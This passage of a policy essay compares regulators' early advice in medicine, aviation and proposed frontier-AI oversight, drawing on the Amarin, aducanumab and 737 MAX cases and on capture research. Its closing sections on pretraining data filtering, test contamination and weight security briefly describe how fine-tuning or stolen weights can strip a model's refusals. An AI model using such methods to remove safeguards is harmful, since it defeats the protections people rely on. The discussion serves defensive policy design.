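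In the breakthrough study, Chandra and colleagues also checked what happened to patients after approval, which is unusual. They compared reports of side effects with the number of prescriptions and found no detectable increase in the rate of reports for breakthrough drugs in the first months on the market. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than about 20 per cent.

They are weaker evidence of whether the drugs worked. The final trials of breakthrough drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random, and 45 points less likely to be double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. Chandra and colleagues argue that simpler trials can be reasonable, for instance when a tumour that would almost never shrink by itself shrinks after treatment. For many other diseases, patients improve without any drug, so a trial without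 a proper comparison group could make a useless medicine look effective. Reports of side effects would not expose that mistake, because a medicine that doesn't work can still be harmless.

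## Binding and non-binding advice

A company is more willing to pay for a trial if it knows that the regulator cannot change its mind about the design. Suppose a trial costs €50 million and has a 30 per cent chance of success, and approval would then bring in €200 million. The trial returns €60 million on average, so it is worth running. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the regulator rejects the design after a successful trial, the average return falls to €48 million. That is less than the trial costs, so the company may well drop the product.

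Binding advice can become outdated before a trial ends, because trials take years. If other researchers discover in the meantime that the agreed measurement does not predict whether patients get better, the regulator has to either approve a medicine that may be useless or break its promise.

### Advice that binds neither side

The European Medicines Agency's advice binds neither the agency nor the company that receives it. In its guidance, EMA explains that its experts answer the company's question using the company's documents and the scientific knowledge available at the time. That knowledge may have changed by the time the company applies to sell the medicine. If it has, the agency recommends that the company ask for new advice instead of relying on the old letter.

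In practice, the arrangement constrains companies more than it constrains the agency. When the agency assesses an application, it considers how closely the company followed the advice and expects a clear justification for any departure. The agency itself promises only to give advice in good faith.

The advice has no legal force, but a company still has to justify departing from it because the committee that adopted the advice letter also judges the application. If Norrvik, the invented asthma company, had kept its 12-week breathing test, the assessors would have started with a written objection to it on file. Norrvik might have answered the objection with new research showing that the breathing test predicts severe attacks.

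### The FDA's special protocol assessment

American law also offers companies a firmer arrangement, the special protocol assessment, in which the FDA agrees in writing to the design and size of a particular study before it begins. These assessments cover pivotal trials, some animal studies and tests of how well a drug keeps in storage.

According to the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the company normally meets the agency first, often at the end of phase 2, and then submits a complete protocol, the detailed plan of the study. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If the company submits unsolicited revisions during that time, the FDA ordinarily treats the request as withdrawn and starts a new 45-day review.

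An agreement covers the critical parts of the design, such as who may take part, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analyses. It does not mean the FDA has endorsed every detail. If the two sides cannot agree, the company may run the trial anyway, and the FDA will judge the results.

Once the study has begun, the law allows only two ways to change the agreement. The company and the FDA can both consent in writing. Otherwise, the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug must decide that a "substantial scientific issue", one "essential" to judging whether the drug is safe and works, has come to light since testing began. The FDA gives several examples:

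- new data that cast doubt on the endpoint
- a safety concern about the drug or others of its type
- a major change in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease
- false or missing information in the company's original request.

These grounds give the FDA a fair amount of discretion. The agency counts cases in which scientists reinterpret what they already knew, so it doesn't have to wait for a new trial. The trade group BIO (2016) asked it to explain more fully what counts as "substantial" and "essential". The final guidance gives examples, but the FDA still decides case by case. A company that faces rescission gets written notice, a chance to meet the agency and a right of appeal.

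An agreement also doesn't guarantee approval. Suppose the FDA has agreed that Norrvik should count severe asthma attacks for a year, and the tablet prevents a quarter of them. Unless a substantial scientific issue has arisen, the FDA cannot object that Norrvik should have counted them for two years. But it can still refuse approval if the tablet damages the liver or the factory cannot make it reliably. If Norrvik had changed the endpoint halfway through the trial without the FDA's consent, the agreement would no longer bind the agency.

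### The Amarin case

In July 2009 the drug company Amarin signed one of these agreements for a trial called ANCHOR. Its drug, Vascepa, is a purified omega-3 fatty acid that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The trial would measure how far triglycerides fell over 12 weeks in people who still had high levels despite taking statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs.

The purpose of treating these patients was to prevent heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Rosebraugh (2015), who directed the FDA office responsible, explains in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh*, that triglycerides served as a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Using a surrogate saves time because triglycerides change within weeks, while counting enough heart attacks takes years.

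In addition to evidence from the surrogate, the FDA wanted Amarin to run a much longer trial, REDUCE-IT, which would count the cardiovascular events themselves. The agency would not review an application based on ANCHOR until REDUCE-IT had enrolled at least half of its patients. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2015), Amarin said that meeting this condition took over 16 months and cost more than $100 million.

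ANCHOR met all its targets. Triglycerides fell by 21.5 percentage points more in the Vascepa group than in the placebo group, and Amarin applied for approval in February 2013. By then, two large trials had raised doubts about using triglycerides as a surrogate for cardiovascular events, and a third reported in March. One trial tested fenofibrate and the other two tested niacin. Both drugs lower triglycerides, but neither significantly reduced cardiovascular events in people already taking statins. The third trial was the most persuasive because it had 25,673 patients.

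In October 2013 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts whether it should approve Vascepa for these patients before REDUCE-IT finished. The panel voted nine to two against. Thirteen days later, the agency rescinded the ANCHOR agreement. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reported that Amarin's shares fell 15 per cent in early after-hours trading. Amarin appealed within the agency and lost. In April 2015 the FDA declined to approve the new use.

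The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York wrote that the FDA "must approve" a drug if the company follows the agreement and the drug meets the agreed benchmarks. That contradicts the FDA's guidance, under which the agency still judges the application as a whole. The court was deciding whether Amarin could promote its drug to doctors for this use, so it did not have to settle what an agreement guarantees.

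REDUCE-IT eventually showed that Vascepa does prevent cardiovascular events. The FDA approved it for that purpose in December 2019, mainly on the trial's results in 8,179 patients, as The Hospitalist (2019) reported. According to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Approves Vascepa to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk* (2019), the approval covers people with raised triglycerides who also have either cardiovascular disease or diabetes plus at least two other risk factors.

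Amarin had argued that fenofibrate and niacin work differently from Vascepa, and it was right that their failure did not mean Vascepa would fail too. The FDA still had good reason to rescind the agreement. If one drug lowers triglycerides and prevents heart attacks, while two others lower triglycerides and apparently don't, a fall in triglycerides is poor evidence that a drug protects the heart. The agency also applied its new view to other companies, removing use alongside statins from the labels of a niacin drug and a fenofibrate drug. If the FDA had been unable to rescind the agreement, patients might have got Vascepa about six years earlier, but only because this particular drug happened to work.

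Amarin's complaint about timing was stronger. The first two disappointing trials came out in 2010 and 2011, well before Amarin applied. Rosebraugh explains that the FDA added the results to the older drugs' labels, but waited for the third, larger trial before removing their approved use alongside statins. That was reasonable, but it meant Amarin learned of the rescission only after finishing ANCHOR and filing its application. The FDA now says it should tell companies of such a decision as early as possible.

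### How often the FDA withdraws an agreement

Rescissions are rare. The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to the FDA. In 2015 Rosebraugh reported ten rescissions out of about 1,000 agreements in the previous seven years alone. The periods differ, but both figures suggest a risk of about one in a hundred.

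The risk is somewhat higher for a company with a good drug, because a rescission does most harm when the trial succeeds. If half of 1,000 trials fail and all ten rescissions affect successful ones, the risk for a successful trial is one in fifty. That would reduce the average return on the €50 million trial in the example from €60 million to €58.8 million, and the trial would still be worth running.

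Each rescission may reduce the value of the whole scheme, though, particularly when the study is complete or nearly so, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*.

Companies use these agreements much less than ordinary advice. In the year to September 2025, the FDA received 133 requests for special protocol assessments, up from 107 the year before, and about 5,200 requests for meetings on drug development. Special protocol assessments are less common partly because only a few kinds of study qualify. Some companies may also prefer to stay free to adjust a trial after it starts.

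The agency reports how many requests it receives and how quickly it answers them, but not how many lead to an agreement or an approved drug.

### Who gains from a promise

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, use a mathematical model to show that a regulator's binding commitment can benefit the regulator as well as the company. In the model, a company pays for research and profits from approval whether or not its product is good. The regulator pays nothing for research, gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Evidence arrives gradually, both sides see it, and the company can give up at any time.

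Suppose the regulator would benefit from approving a product as soon as it is more than 80 per cent sure the product is good. At that point, the regulator is tempted to ask for more research, because the company pays for it. It might hold out until it is 95 per cent sure. Companies expect this, so they give up sooner when early results are disappointing, and some of the products they abandon are good.

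If the regulator instead promises at the start to approve at 90 per cent, companies continue their research for longer. The regulator accepts a slightly higher risk of error with each approval, but it gets more research and more good products. In the model, the promise always makes both sides better off.

The promise is not always best for society. In the model, if research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society does better with a regulator that cannot ask for more research and must decide on whatever the company presents. A regulator that counts the company's research costs as well as the benefit to patients may do best by promising a stricter standard, which discourages companies from spending too long on unpromising drugs.

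The model is less useful for a case like Amarin's, because Henry and Ottaviani assume that everyone knows throughout how strongly each result bears on whether the product is good. No one disputed the ANCHOR results in 2013, but the FDA had changed its view of whether lower triglycerides meant fewer heart attacks. So the model gives a regulator good reason to promise not to ask for more evidence merely because more would be useful, but it does not show that a regulator should promise to keep using a measurement after other trials have discredited it. American law makes roughly this distinction by holding the FDA to the agreed design unless a substantial scientific issue arises.

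### Planned changes to AI-enabled devices

Software often changes, unlike a tablet, which usually stays the same throughout its pivotal trial. A company that sells an AI program for reading X-rays will want to retrain it on new images, and would ordinarily need the FDA to review any significant change. Since December 2022, American law has let the agency authorise some device changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

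The company submits this plan with its marketing application. It describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they might bring. For an AI-enabled device, the methods include collecting new data, retraining the program, testing the result and sending the update to users. A company whose program looks for broken wrists might write:

> Every six months, we will retrain the program on up to 20,000 new X-rays from at least five hospitals. We will then test it on 3,000 X-rays that we have never used in training. We will release the new version only if it finds at least 95 per cent of fractures, raises no more false alarms than the current version, and does no worse in any age group.

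Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the company can release any version that passes, without another review. If a new version finds only 93 per cent of fractures, the company has to keep the old one. If the company wants the program to read ankle X-rays too, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan covers only wrists.

In Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultant who helps companies through FDA review compares these plans to "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code.

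The FDA takes less risk here than in a special protocol assessment, because it has already seen a working version of the device. It only has to judge whether later versions, made the same way and held to the same tests, will also work. The plan does not help a company that is still deciding what to build.

The company also has to control the changes. Some medical products run on another developer's general-purpose AI model, and that developer might update the model without telling the device maker. In August 2026 the FDA asked the industry how to handle such updates. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate for a fixed version of the model and for notice of changes. The FDA also asked whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would leave the company and the agency less to settle in advance.

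### Safety requirements for new aircraft

Aviation regulators make a different kind of early commitment. When a manufacturer applies to certify a new aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settles a certification basis, the list of safety requirements the design must meet. The list starts from the rules in force on the day of the application. For a large airliner, those rules normally stay fixed for five years, so the manufacturer doesn't have to redesign a wing each time the FAA updates them. If certification takes longer, the manufacturer has to meet more recent rules.

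A company that modifies an existing aircraft can often certify the unchanged parts under older rules, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. This saves work but also gives manufacturers a reason to present a new design as a modest change to an old one.

The FAA adds special conditions for a feature that its existing rules did not foresee. It did this in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, and later accepted that the batteries met the conditions. In January 2013 two of them failed within ten days, and one caught fire in an aircraft parked at Boston. The FAA grounded the American 787 fleet until Boeing had redesigned the battery system. Setting the requirements early had limited what the agency could ask for before certification, but it could still act on a danger it discovered later.

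Joby Aviation is developing a new kind of aircraft, an electric air taxi that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. In 2020 it agreed a certification basis with the FAA that treated the aircraft as a small aeroplane subject to special conditions. In May 2022 the FAA decided to certify it in a separate class, for which no complete set of rules existed. The FAA published the final requirements for Joby's aircraft in March 2024, more than three years after the original agreement.

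### Stable standards and stable products

Binding advice can fail because the standard changes or because the product does. Amarin's drug was the same in 2013 as in 2009, but the FDA had lost confidence in the agreed endpoint. If a medical device is built on someone else's AI model, an update to that model might turn the device into something the FDA never considered, even if the tests stay the same.

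A special protocol assessment therefore suits a drug with a fixed formula and an endpoint that researchers have used for decades. A change control plan lets the product change, but only in ways that the company can describe beforehand and the agreed tests can still assess. A certification basis works best for an aircraft that resembles earlier ones, and the FAA has to write new requirements for any unfamiliar features. Non-binding advice requires much less stability, so a regulator can give it on a product unlike any it has seen. The company then bears the risk that the regulator will later change its mind.

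A regulator could also bind itself on only part of a plan. Norrvik's calculation of how many patients it needs uses ordinary statistics, which are unlikely to go out of date during the trial. Whether a breathing test predicts severe asthma attacks is a medical question, and the answer might change. The regulator could promise to accept the calculation for any endpoint the two sides choose, and give only non-binding advice on the breathing test.

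## Whether early advice compromises the regulator

A regulator that helps a company plan its tests may find it harder to reject the product later. At worst, this could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

Early advice might compromise the regulator in several ways. The experts who told Norrvik, the invented asthma company, to count severe attacks may not want to admit three years later that they should have asked for something else. They may also rely too heavily on what Norrvik tells them, because it knows more about its tablet than anyone at the agency. Some of them may hope to work for a drug company one day, and the agency earns fees from giving advice. Large companies may meet the regulator more often than small ones, and so learn earlier what it wants.

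No single remedy solves all of these problems. A new expert assessing Norrvik's application would have no earlier advice to defend, but would still have to work from data that Norrvik collected.

Bias is also hard to distinguish from reliability, because a regulator that keeps to its advice out of pride behaves like one that keeps to it because the advice was good. The FDA has rescinded only about 1% of its special protocol assessments, which may mean that important new findings are rare or that officials dislike going back on an agreement. The Amarin case at least shows that the agency can rescind one.

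### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman investigates how EU institutions behave. In July 2017 Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into whether the European Medicines Agency's advice to companies could bias its later assessments. She questioned the agency and asked companies, national regulators, academics and campaign groups for their views.

The European Ombudsman's main concern was that the same people might advise a company and then assess its medicine. When a company applies for marketing authorisation, the European Medicines Agency's main committee appoints two of its members, called rapporteurs, to lead separate assessments. The Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, from July 2019, reports that in about 10 per cent of assessments in 2017 and 2018, one of the two rapporteurs had also coordinated advice on the same medicine. In one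 case each year, both had. Only about two-thirds of the medicines had received advice, so the overlap among those was closer to 15 per cent.

The agency replied that experts in some fields are scarce, and that barring them from either role could harm public health. It also pointed out that whole committees adopt both the advice and the final opinion, and that its own staff already work on only one of the two. Nearly all the national regulators and industry groups agreed, adding that using the same experts makes the agency more consistent. Many academics and campaign groups thought an adviser might feel bound by earlier advice and fear looking foolish for abandoning it.

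O'Reilly did not identify any medicine that the agency had wrongly approved because of earlier advice. But she thought people are naturally reluctant to contradict themselves, and noted that the experts who write the first drafts can strongly influence what a committee discusses.

The inquiry did not test whether the overlap changed any decisions. Comparing approval rates for medicines with and without the overlap could help test this, but with about ten overlaps a year, it would take around six years to collect enough cases to reliably detect a gap as large as 90 per cent against 75 per cent. Overlaps are probably also more common in specialised fields, where approval rates may differ for other reasons.

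O'Reilly suggested that the agency separate advisers from assessors as far as possible and always appoint at least one rapporteur who was new to the medicine. If it had to appoint a former adviser, it should publish its reasons. She also wanted it to publish a detailed log of its advice, with the experts' names, once it had assessed the medicine.

In *EMA takes note of the European Ombudsman's decision on pre-submission activities*, the European Medicines Agency defended early advice on the grounds that a badly designed trial can deprive patients of a good medicine. It then accepted much of what the Ombudsman had asked for. By November 2019 it had agreed to keep a log of its advice, publish the advice once a medicine was on sale, and separate the roles of advising on a medicine and evaluating it as far as possible, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency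 and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019).

In February 2025, the European Medicines Agency wrote the separation into its *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles*, under which neither rapporteur should in principle have coordinated advice on the same product. The agency can make an exception for one of them if nobody else has comparable expertise, but never for both.

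The advisers' independence may soon matter more. *Getting Ready For The EU Pharma Package Part 3* (Zhuleku, 2026) describes a reform of EU medicines law that negotiators provisionally agreed on in December 2025. Under the reform, a company could get longer protection from competitors if it compares its medicine with an existing treatment chosen on the basis of the agency's advice. The choice of comparator could then be worth a lot of money to the company, even before anyone knows the trial's result.

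### Biogen and aducanumab

The best-known accusation that a drug regulator got too close to a company concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Biogen later analysed the data that had come in since and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent less than those on placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit.

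From the summer of 2019, FDA staff worked with Biogen to interpret the conflicting results. In November 2020 the agency asked a panel of outside experts whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, under its accelerated approval scheme, on the grounds that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients.

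*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a December 2022 staff report on an investigation by two US House committees, found that the FDA and Biogen, the drug's maker, had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. The true number is unknown because the FDA did not keep proper records of all of them. The agency and the company also wrote a joint briefing document for the expert panel instead of the usual separate ones. The report concluded that this document did not adequately reflect disagreement inside the FDA, where a statistician had argued that the evidence was too weak. The FDA had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks' review.

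The FDA's internal review found that its contacts with Biogen had been appropriate, and the agency said that talking often to companies is part of its job. The European Medicines Agency recommended against approving the drug in December 2021. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

This case is worrying, but much of the contact concerned trials that had already ended rather than plans, so it was not early advice in the European agency's sense. FDA staff were helping Biogen interpret the results when both sides knew which interpretation would favour the drug. A regulator that tells Larkfield, the invented AI developer, to recruit 400 people per group doesn't yet know whether the study will make Larkfield's model look safe or dangerous. But if it later helps Larkfield explain away a bad result, it has started to argue Larkfield's case.

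Separate staff would not have been enough either. A critic inside the FDA said the evidence was weak, but more senior officials approved the drug.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a company for information. The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf.

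Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful but let a single sensor trigger it. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the regulator, the FAA, in its 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. It found that Boeing had withheld important information about the plane's software, and that the FAA had delegated too much to notice. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts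 after Boeing objected. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that employees had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements.

Letting a company's employees certify its product goes much further than giving the company advice, but an adviser can easily end up as badly informed as the FAA was. Suppose a regulator approves of Larkfield's virus filter in January, and in April Larkfield loosens the filter because it is also removing useful biology papers. If Larkfield doesn't mention the change, the regulator's advice will be about a filter that Larkfield no longer uses, and Larkfield can still tell the public that it consulted the government.

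In 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf. A duty to report changes would similarly help an AI regulator, but the regulator would still need some way to discover changes that a developer hadn't reported.

### Research on regulatory capture

These cases became famous because they went badly, so they don't show how often close contact causes harm. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has long studied the FDA, argues that people are too quick to diagnose capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), he and David Moss set a demanding standard for that diagnosis. A critic should say what the public interest requires, show that the regulator has moved away from it towards what the industry wants, and show that the industry deliberately caused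 the shift.

Carpenter had already shown in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that a regulator's decisions can favour particular firms even if it has not been captured. He used a mathematical model of a regulator that responds to political pressure and learns about products over time. Suppose one company develops the first treatment for a fatal disease and four others later develop similar ones. Patients will press the regulator hard to approve the first drug quickly, and less hard for the fifth. The first company therefore gets a faster decision, even though the regulator was responding to patients and not to the company.

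A regulator that treats large companies better is not necessarily captured. In Europe, for example, large drug companies win approval much more often than small ones, but this may be because they submit better evidence.

Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a system of compulsory tests and government approval would risk capture, but he does not settle the question and mostly discusses whether such a system could work at all. He expects it to be more feasible if there are only a few developers, because a regulator can keep track of them. This creates a trade-off, since a regulator that deals with only a few companies will also get to know them well, which could increase the risk of capture.

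Studies of individual incentives have found mixed results. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) found that outside experts with financial ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its product. Experts who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

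But the hope of a better job can also make officials stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On the whole, their results suggest that lawyers hoping to move into private practice pursued cases more aggressively, presumably to show their skill. Whether officials become stricter or more lenient may depend on what future employers value. A law firm wants someone who can win difficult cases, while a patent applicant may be happy to hire an examiner who was generous.

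None of these studies measures the effect of early advice. The closest evidence is that companies that asked the European Medicines Agency for advice succeeded only slightly more often than companies that never asked. If asking made the agency much more lenient, one would expect a clear gap. This is only moderately reassuring, because the companies that asked may have had harder cases, and leniency could have offset the added difficulty.

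### Accusations of capture in AI policy

In AI policy, people mostly use "regulatory capture" for large companies asking for rules that would hold back their competitors. On 2 December 2026 the news site Axios reported that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had called for limits on frontier AI. The measures Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted included compulsory risk assessments and outside audits, and he suggested letting the government block training. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

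Sacks argued in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, and it doesn't require a regulator to meet the company every month. But it mostly works after the harm has happened, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

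A rule requiring consultation could burden small developers more than large ones. If consulting a regulator costs $2 million in staff time, it adds 0.2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 10 per cent to the cost of a $20 million one. A large developer might therefore welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

But a company can also benefit from a good rule. Restaurants with clean kitchens gain from hygiene inspections, and that is no reason to abolish the inspections. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would have to show that the rules depart from the public interest, not only that Anthropic likes them. A useful test would be whether the large developers still supported the rules if small training runs were exempt, since the rules would then do much less to keep out newcomers.

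Some people who want strict regulation share the suspicion. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei favours rules that would require the rest of the industry to do what Anthropic already does. He particularly doubts Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks inside AI companies. Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the law requires it. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Karpf distrusts the large developers, as Sacks does, but concludes that the government should do more rather than less.

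A more concrete complaint concerns the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The White House finished it on 1 August 2026 and previewed it to selected technology companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers, but did not publish it. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right had asked the White House to publish it.

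They had a good case. If the framework favours particular kinds of test, a company that has read it can prepare for those tests during training, while its competitors have to guess. This can happen even if every official is honest. There may be good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but those reasons would apply to the large companies too.

### Remedies and their costs

Separating advisers from assessors is the obvious remedy for a regulator's reluctance to reverse its earlier advice, but it requires twice as many experts. Suppose a regulator has six people who can judge Larkfield's laboratory study. If three of them advise Larkfield, only three can assess the results, and a second developer with a similar study may have to wait. The new assessors may also disagree with the advice simply because their tastes differ, which makes the advice less valuable. The European compromise of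 one new lead assessor and, if necessary, one former adviser would suit a small field like AI evaluation.

Written records would have helped in the aducanumab case. The FDA's minutes cover its formal meetings, but informal calls and emails can go unrecorded. Recording every contact takes time, and people may speak less frankly if they expect outsiders to read the record. A short note of what the company asked, what the regulator advised and why would provide most of the benefit, and would also help a new assessor understand the advice.

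There is a strong case for publishing such notes after a delay. Industry groups told the Ombudsman that companies would become reluctant to ask for advice if competitors could read it before the medicine was on sale. CPME (2019), which represents European doctors, wanted the agency to publish a report on its advice by the time it authorised the medicine. But with a delay, outsiders learn about bad advice too late to object, and advice on abandoned products may never be published.

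An AI regulator could not simply wait until a model is released to publish its advice, because the developer might use the model internally for years. It could publish the advice a fixed time after training ends, such as 12 months. It would have to leave out some details, such as a list of the virus papers that Larkfield's filter missed, because they would help people who want to cause harm.

Fee waivers reduce one barrier, as Norrvik's 90 per cent discount did, but the regulator has to recover the money from taxpayers or larger firms. Waivers don't reduce the staff time needed to prepare a good request, or help small developers who were never shown the framework. Publishing general guidance would address these problems better. Once the regulator has told Larkfield that 100 people per group is too few, for example, it can tell everyone else without naming Larkfield.

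Limits on changing jobs are probably the hardest remedy to apply in AI. A rule might bar officials from joining a company they have advised until two years after they leave the government. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that evaluators on a fifth of that salary would eventually apply for them. With that pay gap, a strict rule could keep many good people from joining the regulator. A narrower rule would require officials to stop working on a company's case as soon as they discuss a job with it. That is easier to accept, but it doesn't cover an official who is only hoping for an offer.

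The regulator also needs a way to check what developers tell it. It could run some tests itself, inspect a sample of the training data, and compare the finished model with the plan it reviewed. This requires money, computing power and access to the company's most valuable secrets, which the regulator would have to protect from theft. Without these checks, even honest and independent officials could give Larkfield sensible advice about a planned model, and the company could train a different one without their knowing.

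## What can be settled before training, and what cannot

When a drug company asks for advice on a pivotal trial, the drug already exists, so the advice changes only how the company tests it. The closest equivalent for Larkfield, the invented AI developer, is to agree its evaluation plan with the regulator before the evaluation starts, which it could do after training. If training ends in May and the regulator says in June that 100 people per group is too few, Larkfield can still enlarge the study before it starts in July.

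So the record in medicine is a reason to consult before testing. The case for consulting before training also requires either that some decisions become very hard to change once training starts or that training itself is dangerous. The danger has a parallel in medicine, where the FDA reviews a company's plan before the first human trial because the trial could injure participants.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier models much as aircraft are certified. Before training, the developer would describe the model and its data, give a timetable, predict what the model will be able to do at successive checkpoints, set out its safety measures and show that its data centres are secure. The developer and the regulator would use the months of training to write and agree the tests for release, which the developer would run afterwards.

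### Removing hazardous knowledge

Training data is probably the hardest thing to change later, because a developer has no reliable way to make a model forget.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learnt. Some were trained on ordinary data. For others, the researchers first removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents, then a smaller AI model to select which of those to delete.

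The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the kind of material that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about as much text as 2,000 books. Safeguards added in post-training have usually failed within a few dozen steps of such training.

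Other experiments had similar results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker, Panickssery and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a filter that cut a model's margin over random guessing by a third on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model could match the medical knowledge of the largest filtered models with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models in this study and in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than frontier ones.

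A major limitation of filtering is that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information if given it, for example by a search tool. The filter is most valuable when outsiders can retrain the model, either because the developer has published its weights (the full set of parameters) or because someone has stolen them. While the weights stay private, Larkfield can also monitor how people use the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator should ask whether Larkfield intends to publish the weights before deciding how strict the filter needs to be.

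The regulator could also use statistics to improve the plan. Suppose the virus filter has let through 20 million papers, and Larkfield's biologists find two dangerous ones in a random sample of 5,000. The best estimate is that 8,000 dangerous papers remain, but because the sample contained only two, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,000 to 29,000. Larkfield would learn much more if the biologists spent most of their time on papers that the filter had nearly removed, where mistakes are likely to be. Following this advice before training would take almost no extra work. Afterwards, Larkfield would have to train again from scratch or from an early checkpoint to act on it.

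### Keeping the test questions out

If Larkfield's 600 test questions slip into the training data, the mistake is less serious than a bad filter, because Larkfield can write new questions. The scores can still mislead people until someone notices. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new school maths problems to match a popular public set. Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones, but the best models of the time did about as well on both.

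Searching for exact copies won't catch a translated or reworded question. A regulator might ask Larkfield to search for close paraphrases too, and to apply the same rule in post-training, when staff may write practice tasks that happen to resemble the test.

A regulator could avoid much of this by writing its own questions and keeping them secret. It would then need no promise about Larkfield's training data. But good questions are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the website LessWrong, estimates the cost of testing people on 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task, to establish how hard it is for humans, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

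Early consultation could itself cause a leak. If the regulator publishes Larkfield's evaluation plan before training, the plan may end up in the web pages Larkfield trains its model on, and the model could learn which tests to expect. The regulator should wait to publish the plan until Larkfield has finished collecting its data, or make sure the filter removes it.

### Security and containment

Once someone steals a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back. The thief can run the model without supervision and train away its refusals. *Certified Safe* proposes rating data centres by the kind of attacker they can keep out, from criminals with modest resources to the intelligence service of a major country, and allowing developers to train the most capable models only in the best-protected ones.

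A half-trained model is less useful to a thief than a finished one, so some protections can wait. For example, Larkfield could later reduce the number of staff with access to the weights. Moving a run to another data centre would be much harder, because few buildings can hold tens of thousands of suitable chips. The choice of site is therefore nearly permanent once training starts.

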